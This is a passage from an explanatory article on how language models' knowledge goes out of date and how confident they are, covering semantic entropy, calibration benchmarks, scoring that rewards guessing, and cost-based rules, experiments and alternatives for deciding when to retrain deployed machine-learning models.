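The largest models in this test mostly did indicate where their knowledge ended. But every question named a month, which is an obvious cue that a model's knowledge may be unreliable. The question about lead in blood contained no date, so it lacked this cue.

### What search and retrieval repair

Retrieval adds documents to the question, so the model can copy a new fact from them instead of recalling an old one. This can make the age of its training data almost irrelevant. In a second earnings test, Li, Wan and colleagues gave the models recent financial reports and asked them to forecast the next quarter. Errors roughly doubled for the later quarters, apparently because those quarters were harder to forecast. Errors also grew for the older comparison model, and no model's extra loss was statistically significant.

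However, retrieval does not always remove the decline. *Are LLMs Prescient?* gave two models of that period news articles up to various dates, and the models' accuracy still fell over time. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date, and that a search may return incomplete results. In the lead example, a model that treats the limit as settled may not look it up, and if it does, it may find the American page first.

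Giving a model documents also does not make its confidence reliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models answer questions from evidence and state their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's model gave about 98 on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The test measures how well models use evidence, so it applies to drift only when a search has already found the new fact.

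### Three signals of uncertainty

Suppose that somebody asks a model who runs an invented company, Norvik. Anna Berg ran it when the training data ended, and Carl Lund has since replaced her. The model answers ten times, with random sampling switched on:

| Answer | Times | Person named |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg" | 5 | Berg |
| "The chief executive is Anna Berg." | 3 | Berg |
| "David Holm" | 2 | Holm |

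The **token probability** of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "Anna" a probability of 50% as the first token and then gives "Berg" 98%, the answer "Anna Berg" has a probability of 49%. This understates how strongly the model favours Berg, because the model might also name her in a longer sentence, which has its own probability. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. An operator can compute them with another model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the other model's uncertainty.

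Stated confidence is a number, such as "95%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the prompt's wording can change it without changing what the model can answer. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on an earlier date, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

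**Semantic entropy** measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations, answers that a model makes up. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language-inference model to check each pair of answers. If each implies the other, put them in the same group.
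3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

Here 80% of the answers name Berg and 20% name Holm, so the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.49 bits, because the two ways of naming Berg would count as disagreement. If all ten answers had named different people, the semantic entropy would be 3.32 bits.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a simple linear model to estimate semantic entropy from the network's internal features. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate designed to require less computation.

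### Why consistent answers can be out of date

Suppose that the training text mentioned Berg more often, so that all ten answers name her. Semantic entropy is then zero, the token probabilities are high and the model gives its confidence as 99%, even though Lund runs the company.

None of the three signals uses information about the company from after the training data ended. As *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution. It can detect when the model's answers vary, as when it invents a different name each time, but the model may give the same outdated answer every time. The duplicates that Cheng and colleagues found make this more likely, since many old copies of a page contain the old answer. Sampling more answers only estimates the same distribution more precisely, just as ten networks trained on the same old purchases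 would classify the new fraud the same way.

An early theory of hallucination by Kalai and Vempala has a similar limitation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theory defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the distribution of documents that the training text comes from. If that distribution predates the change, "Anna Berg runs Norvik" still counts as a fact.

A model could in principle learn which facts tend to change. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) trained a model on text labelled with its date. Like the others tested, it could not predict facts that changed after training, but its confidence differed more between facts that had changed in the past and facts that had not. Such a model might be less sure of a company's chief executive than of a person's place of birth, though it still could not name a new chief executive.

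### Calibration on hard questions

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, worsened the model's calibration. The probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. This result covers only token probabilities on one kind of exam, for a model that is now old.

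Recent figures mostly concern stated confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in expected calibration error (ECE). In the earlier example with 100 predictions, it would be 0.069 instead of 0.065. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results of May 2026 by model:

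| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

When the exam first appeared, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. On Scale's later list, the most accurate model was right 54.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points, while the lowest error of any model was 20 points.

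Humanity's Last Exam exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Reviewers considered a question only if several language models had failed it, or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. A model that correctly answers 80% of questions of a certain kind, and gives its confidence as 80%, will look badly overconfident on the ones that earlier models got wrong. Some of the official answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40% to 48% and lowered its calibration error from 56 to 49 percentage points.

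More importantly, these results do not concern drift, because the answers to the exam questions do not change over time. A model could do well on the exam and still confidently name a company's former chief executive as the current one.

Language models' confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, then tried to resolve them. Its average estimate across 87 problems was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The estimates were still useful for choosing problems, because a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one 71% of the time. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, but their stated confidence did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Human experts' ratings of each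 experiment's predictability tracked the models' accuracy much better.

Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models by the Brier score (the squared error) of their stated confidence. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. But on questions whose answers nobody could know, models tended to state 25% even though they were right far more often than that.

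### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring language models teaches them to guess. The paper shows that training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. It argues that later training does not remove these errors because tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth making, so a developer who selects models by their scores will favour those that never decline.

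Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to announce the deduction in advance. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses four points, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Kang and colleagues used the same reward to train image classifiers to decline unfamiliar images.

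The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that an incentive exists, and developers can respond to other incentives too. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after its cutoff, although models of its generation competed on ordinary accuracy tests.

Declining to answer can also forfeit correct answers. GPT-5 picked the right value for 61% of the facts it had labeled as unknown, partly because some guesses among four options succeed. With a deduction of one point per error, answering all of those questions would add an average of 0.22 points each, so declining would lower the score. With a deduction of four points, answering would lose an average of 0.95 points each. The right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error does in a particular use, so one public test cannot determine it for everyone.

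Deducting points for wrong answers helps with outdated facts only if the model is less confident when the answer may have changed. If all ten of its answers name Anna Berg and it is 99% sure, it will still name her when a wrong answer loses four points. Developers could train a model to decline questions about events after its cutoff. But the model may learn to react to recent dates in the question, which would not help with questions that mention no date, such as most questions about safe levels of lead.

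## Deciding when to retrain

After a drift alarm, an operator knows that something has changed, but not whether a newly trained network would do better than the old one. Even if it would, the improvement may not justify the computing, labelling and testing that retraining requires.

### What to check after an alarm

A shift in the data may not reduce a model's accuracy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) screened a public collection of 590,000 payment transactions for a retraining experiment. Of the collection's 428 features, 190 had shifted significantly between the earlier and later records, but models did not consistently lose accuracy as a result.

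A harmful change may also affect only cases that the model rarely receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers who mostly ask about mansions. If only studio apartment prices have changed, retraining would hardly improve the predictions those customers get.

Sometimes the equipment is at fault. If a hospital thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a network retrained on its readings will adapt to Fahrenheit and fail again when somebody corrects the setting. If one measurement jumps suddenly while related ones stay the same, that is a reason to inspect the device before retraining.

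There may also be too little new data to learn from. If 1% of purchases are fraudulent, the first 2,000 purchases after a change contain only about 20 frauds. To check whether there is enough data, an operator can train a candidate network on some of the recent cases and compare it with the old network on the rest. If the old network makes errors that the candidate avoids on 4% of cases, and the reverse happens on 2%, the comparison needs about 1,170 labelled cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

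### Adding up errors and retrainings

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put errors and retrainings into one total. They divide time into T periods, such as months. The network makes N predictions per period, each error costs e, and each retraining costs c. A schedule with r retrainings then has

total cost = eN × (αr + Σ_t p_t), with α = c/(eN)

where p_t is the error rate in period t of whichever network is in use. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

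Suppose that a network makes 10,000 predictions a month, each error costs $5 and each retraining costs $20,000. Then α is 0.4, so one retraining costs as much as 4,000 errors. Suppose also that the error rate is 5% in the first month after each retraining and rises by 2 percentage points every month. The average monthly costs are:

| Retraining interval | Errors | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
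| 1 month | $2,500 | $20,000 | $22,500 |
| 3 months | $3,500 | $6,667 | $10,167 |
| 6 months | $5,000 | $3,333 | $8,333 |
| 7 months | $5,500 | $2,857 | $8,357 |
| 12 months | $8,000 | $1,667 | $9,667 |

Retraining every six months costs the least. Monthly retraining costs by far the most of the intervals in the table, because the operator spends $20,000 each time to prevent a rise in the error rate that would cost only $1,000 in the following month.

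A general rule follows from the two parts of the cost that depend on the interval. Let g be the rise in the error rate per period and k the number of periods between retrainings. The cost of the extra errors grows as eNgk/2, while the cost of retraining falls as c/k. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives eNg/2 = c/k², so the best interval is

k = √(2c / (eNg)) = √(2α/g)

In the example, the best interval is √(0.8/0.02), or about 6.3 months. Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of retraining only doubles the best interval. Rough estimates are good enough for most purposes, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the sum of these two costs by 25%, here from about $6,300 to $7,900 a month.

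If it takes a month to train, test and install each new network, every network in use is a month older than in the table. The extra age adds $1,000 to the monthly cost but does not change the best retraining interval.

The rule assumes that accuracy declines steadily. Suppose instead that the error rate is normally 5% but jumps to 25% about once every two years, at an unpredictable time, and stays there until the operator retrains. The error rate then rises by an average of 0.83 points a month, so the rule gives an interval of 9.8 months. No other fixed interval does better, but any fixed schedule works poorly for such jumps. Most retrainings happen when nothing has changed, and after a jump the old network stays in use for almost five months on average, which costs an extra $10,000 a month. Late responses and retrainings together cost about $4,100 a month.

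An operator who notices each jump and installs a new network within a month would spend $30,000 every two years, or $1,250 a month. But four needless retrainings in those two years would make this more expensive than the schedule. So alarms are worth more when drift is sudden, but only if false alarms are rare or somebody checks them before retraining.

Regol and colleagues also conclude that if training one period later changes the error rate by at most L, the optimal schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. This can't be right when retraining is cheap. With a single period, the formula gives a limit below one, yet one retraining is worthwhile whenever it lowers the error rate by L and α is smaller than L. The last line of their proof reverses an inequality, but the lemma before it is sound and supports a limit of T + 1 − √(α/L).

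Over 12 months in the steady example, the corrected formula gives an upper limit of eight retrainings, though the cheapest schedule has only one. The limit is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether, which it does when the cost per retraining, α, exceeds LT². In this example LT² is $144,000, but retraining stops being worthwhile at any cost above $36,000.

### Schedules and alarms in experiments

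Dasari compared a fixed schedule with two kinds of alarm on artificial streams of 10,000 cases, in which the drift began halfway. One alarm went off when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model came into use only after a delay of 11, 105 or 520 cases. The models were simple linear classifiers that stayed fixed between retrainings. The table shows accuracy after the drift began:

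| Policy | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining performed best under sudden drift, where alarms should have had the advantage. It also had the highest average accuracy on records of network intrusions and loan defaults. It was outperformed under recurring drift, but not by a statistically significant margin.

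The error threshold did badly mainly because of false alarms. It was set at 27%, while the normal error rate was 23.8%. With only 200 cases, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone would often push it over the threshold. When the delay was short and the drift sudden, this policy averaged 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. A long delay blocked some of the early retrainings and raised accuracy after the drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its permitted retrainings under gradual drift.

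These results are strong evidence against alarms that automatically trigger retraining on noisy data, but weaker evidence against alarms in general. A less sensitive threshold or a quick check of each alarm would have left retrainings available for after the drift. The schedule had a problem too, because the system skipped every other retraining when each one took 520 cases and was due every 500.

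Updating the model slightly after each labelled case had the largest effect in Dasari's study. With these updates, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But every label in the experiment arrived immediately after the prediction, and the study used linear models, which are much easier to update safely than neural networks.

Labels often arrive late, which should make error-based alarms less effective. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested a policy for this situation that learns from the results of its earlier decisions. It reports that the policy outperformed common rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. Because the number was the same, any difference between the policy and that schedule must come from when the retrainings happened.

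*A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) combines several drift measures into one score and retrains when the score passes a threshold. This system reached the same 75% average accuracy as a fixed schedule, but it retrained an average of 1.4 times instead of 3 and cost a third less. Because the two methods retrained a different number of times, a fixed schedule with fewer retrainings might have saved as much. Winter and colleagues compared alarms with evenly spaced retraining, using the same number of retrainings for both, and found that even spacing brought most of the benefit of alarms.

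### Estimating the cost of an old model

Drift detectors don't account for the cost of retraining. CARA, the cost-aware retraining algorithm of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, compares that cost with the estimated extra errors from keeping the old model. It bases the estimate on recent labelled data and a batch of new inputs that need predictions.

1. For each query, CARA averages the model's errors on the recent labelled data, with more weight on cases similar to the query.
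2. It does the same with the data on which the model was trained, and subtracts the result. If the queries have merely become harder, the two averages are similar and the difference stays small.
3. It adds up the differences over all queries and retrains if the total reaches a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold that would have been cheapest on past data.

In the house-price example, the errors on studio apartments would get little weight because studios are unlike mansions. One other version of CARA adds up the estimated cost since the last retraining, and another searches past data for the best fixed interval between retrainings.

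The table shows the number of retrainings and the accuracy of the first version and two drift detectors, averaged over a range of retraining costs:

| Data | CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4, 68% | 20.0, 72% | 11.6, 73% |
| Flight delays | 27.7, 60% | 24.0, 62% | 10.6, 60% |
| Forest cover | 16.6, 66% | 43.2, 80% | 26.0, 76% |

On these averages, ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets, and CARA retrained more often than either detector on the flight data. The paper's abstract, however, claims that CARA is more accurate than the detectors with fewer retrainings. CARA's advantage is that it retrains less when retraining is expensive. Its total cost was 6% to 26% above the lowest possible with hindsight, compared with 74% to 286% for ADWIN. But these totals favour CARA, because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis calculated them from CARA's own estimates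 of the extra errors, not from the actual errors on the queries.

### Forecasting future accuracy

Retraining uses resources now to lower error rates later, so the decision depends on how accurate the old and new networks will be. Regol and colleagues forecast both accuracies with a method they call the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF).

1. The operator trains a model on the data of each past period and measures its error rate in later periods. In most of the experiments, this gave 21 error rates to learn from.
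2. A linear regression learns to predict the error rate from the training date, the date of use, the time between them, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. The method turns each prediction into a probability distribution, which represents the uncertainty of the forecast.
4. It works out the distribution of total cost up to a chosen end date, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model. Both calculations include the later retrainings that the same rule would order.
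5. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. When new results arrive, it fits the regression again.

Comparing 95th percentiles means preparing for an unfavourable outcome. Suppose that keeping the old model will probably cost $50,000 but has a 5% chance of costing more than $90,000. If retraining will probably cost $55,000, with a 5% chance of more than $70,000, the method retrains. Regol and colleagues compared this method with a version that used the median, and the 95th-percentile version did better on five of six datasets.

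They compared UPF with drift detectors and a modified form of CARA on five real datasets and two artificial ones. For each method, they calculated the total cost at ten values of α, ranging from free retraining to retraining so costly that it is never worthwhile, and took the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, and the scale differs between rows of the table. The table shows the best of six detector settings and the best of CARA's three versions.

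| Data | Best detector | Best CARA | UPF | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Animal photographs | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Artificial covariate shift | 0.3893 | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
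| Artificial concept drift | 0.0753 | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |

The abstract says that UPF "consistently outperforms" the alternatives, but CARA did better on the flight data. UPF's lead over the next best method was 18% on the animal photographs, 8% on the artificial concept drift and 5% on electricity prices. On the other three datasets, its lead was below 0.5%.

Most of the models were sets of decision trees. Only the experiment on animal photographs used neural networks, and it had just three trials. UPF's largest gain came on the photographs, which is encouraging for expensive networks but is only one result.

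On the electricity data, when the cost of retraining was high (α = 0.9), UPF almost never retrained, and its total cost of 2.69 was close to the 2.68 of the best schedule chosen with perfect hindsight. When the cost of retraining was low (α = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times in eight periods and reached 75% accuracy. The best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%, so UPF retrained far too rarely, but it still had the lowest total cost of any practical method. ADWIN retrained about once in both settings because it does not use α.

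Operators will rarely know α exactly. On the game reviews, UPF's cost rose by more than 1% only when α was very wrong, and setting α too high did more harm than setting it too low. A more serious limitation is that the regression is fitted to past declines. If accuracy has always fallen slowly, the forecast will not predict the first sudden fall, so the operator still needs an alarm or a regular audit of labelled cases.

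### What retraining can damage

Further training on new data alone can make a network less accurate under earlier conditions, which is a problem if those conditions return. If a shop updates its sales-forecasting network only on summer data, the network may predict the next winter's sales badly. Mixing stored examples from earlier seasons into the new training data reduces this forgetting. The shop can also keep a copy of the winter network and switch back to it when winter returns.

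Retraining on only recent data keeps a network current but gives it fewer examples to learn from. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which contains only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which uses all the data. In the earlier fraud example, 99% of small late-night purchases used to be genuine and now only 40% are. A network trained on twelve old months and one new month of equal size would estimate about 94%. A network trained on the new month alone would correctly estimate 40%, but would have only a thirteenth as much data for learning everything else. Dasari saw a small window reduce accuracy on the loan records. Among models updated after each case, one that was never retrained had an accuracy of 71.5%, while one retrained on a schedule had 70.2%, because each retraining discarded some of what the model had learned from older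 loans.

Using the network can also change the labels it later learns from. Suppose that half of the patients with certain test results would die without intensive treatment. A network flags them, doctors treat them, and only 30% die. The recorded deaths are correct, but they now reflect the risk with treatment. A network retrained on them will estimate a risk of 30% for future patients with the same results. If the hospital reserves intensive treatment for risks above 40%, those patients will not receive it, and their death rate will return to 50%. In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of such feedback on hospital models.

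The same feedback can trigger a false alarm before anyone retrains. The first network predicted that 50% of these patients would die and 30% did, so it looks overconfident because doctors acted on its warnings. A hospital therefore needs to record which patients doctors treated in response to a prediction, and account for this when it evaluates or retrains the network. A bank has a similar problem because it never learns whether the purchases it blocks were fraudulent. The bank can let a small random share of them through to find out, but a hospital cannot ethically withhold treatment for the same purpose.

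A retrained network may perform worse on shifted inputs than the old one merely because it was trained with a different random seed. Before replacing the old network, an operator can run both on the same live cases without acting on the new one's outputs, and check separately that the new network still works on data from older conditions and small groups.

### Cheaper responses

Retraining is not always the cheapest remedy, and for some faults it is the wrong one.

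| What has changed | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A sensor, unit or software setting | Repair it, or go back to the old software |
| Only the frequencies of the classes | Recalibration |
| The look of the inputs, but not the answers | Test-time adaptation |
| New classes have appeared | Abstention, then retraining with the new classes |
| The right answers | Abstention, then retraining on new labels |
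| Earlier conditions have returned | Rollback to the network from that time |

Recalibration is enough under label shift if the operator knows the new class frequencies, as in the earlier scan example. An operator with some new labels can also correct general overconfidence by fitting a new temperature. Neither adjustment helps if the network can no longer tell ill patients from healthy ones.

Test-time adaptation updates part of a deployed network using the unlabelled inputs it receives. One simple version recalculates the averages that the network uses to rescale its features. If a new camera makes every image darker, this can bring the features back to their usual range. But if a batch contains unusually many ill patients, its average features differ because of the illness, and rescaling them can make the patients look healthier. Since the method uses no labels, it also cannot detect when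 the right answers have changed.

Abstention means passing doubtful cases to a person. In the worked example an error costs $5, so if a reliable review costs $1, reviewing is worthwhile for any case with more than a 20% chance of error. After the jump to a 25% error rate, reviewing all 10,000 cases would cost $10,000 a month, compared with $12,500 for the errors. The operator could therefore stop relying on the network until its replacement is ready. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would save more, but after concept drift the network's confidence may no longer identify them. The operator may have to use an audit to choose them by type, such as all small late-night purchases.

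Rollback, which means reinstalling an earlier version, is the quickest remedy when a retrained network performs worse than its predecessor. The operator must have kept both the old network and the software that prepared its inputs, because the old network can fail if its inputs arrive in a different format. Rollback does not help when the world has changed and the earlier version is even more out of date.

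### Monitoring in practice

All these decisions depend on measurements that many operators do not have. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes monitoring difficulties collected from 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report concentrates on generative AI and records what people said without measuring how common each problem is.

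It lists three barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended: the difficulty of detecting drift and lost performance, the lack of reliable correct answers to compare with, and the work of tracking performance over a long time. It also identifies setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. Without a baseline error rate, an operator cannot estimate how fast errors are growing, and the square-root rule requires that estimate. Some participants were unsure what to do after monitoring had found an anomaly.

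Other barriers lie outside the monitoring team's control. Vendors release new versions quickly, and companies that use another firm's model often cannot inspect it. Monitoring also costs money and needs qualified staff. One inexpensive improvement is to write down in advance who investigates an alarm, how many cases they will label, and what loss of accuracy justifies retraining or rollback.

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can have some retraining authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes to a device's AI software, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new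 submission for each one. For example, a plan might cover retraining on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above a stated minimum.

Such a plan can also make each retraining cheaper, which favors retraining more often. In the worked example, cutting the cost of a retraining from $20,000 to $5,000 would shorten the best interval from about six months to about three.
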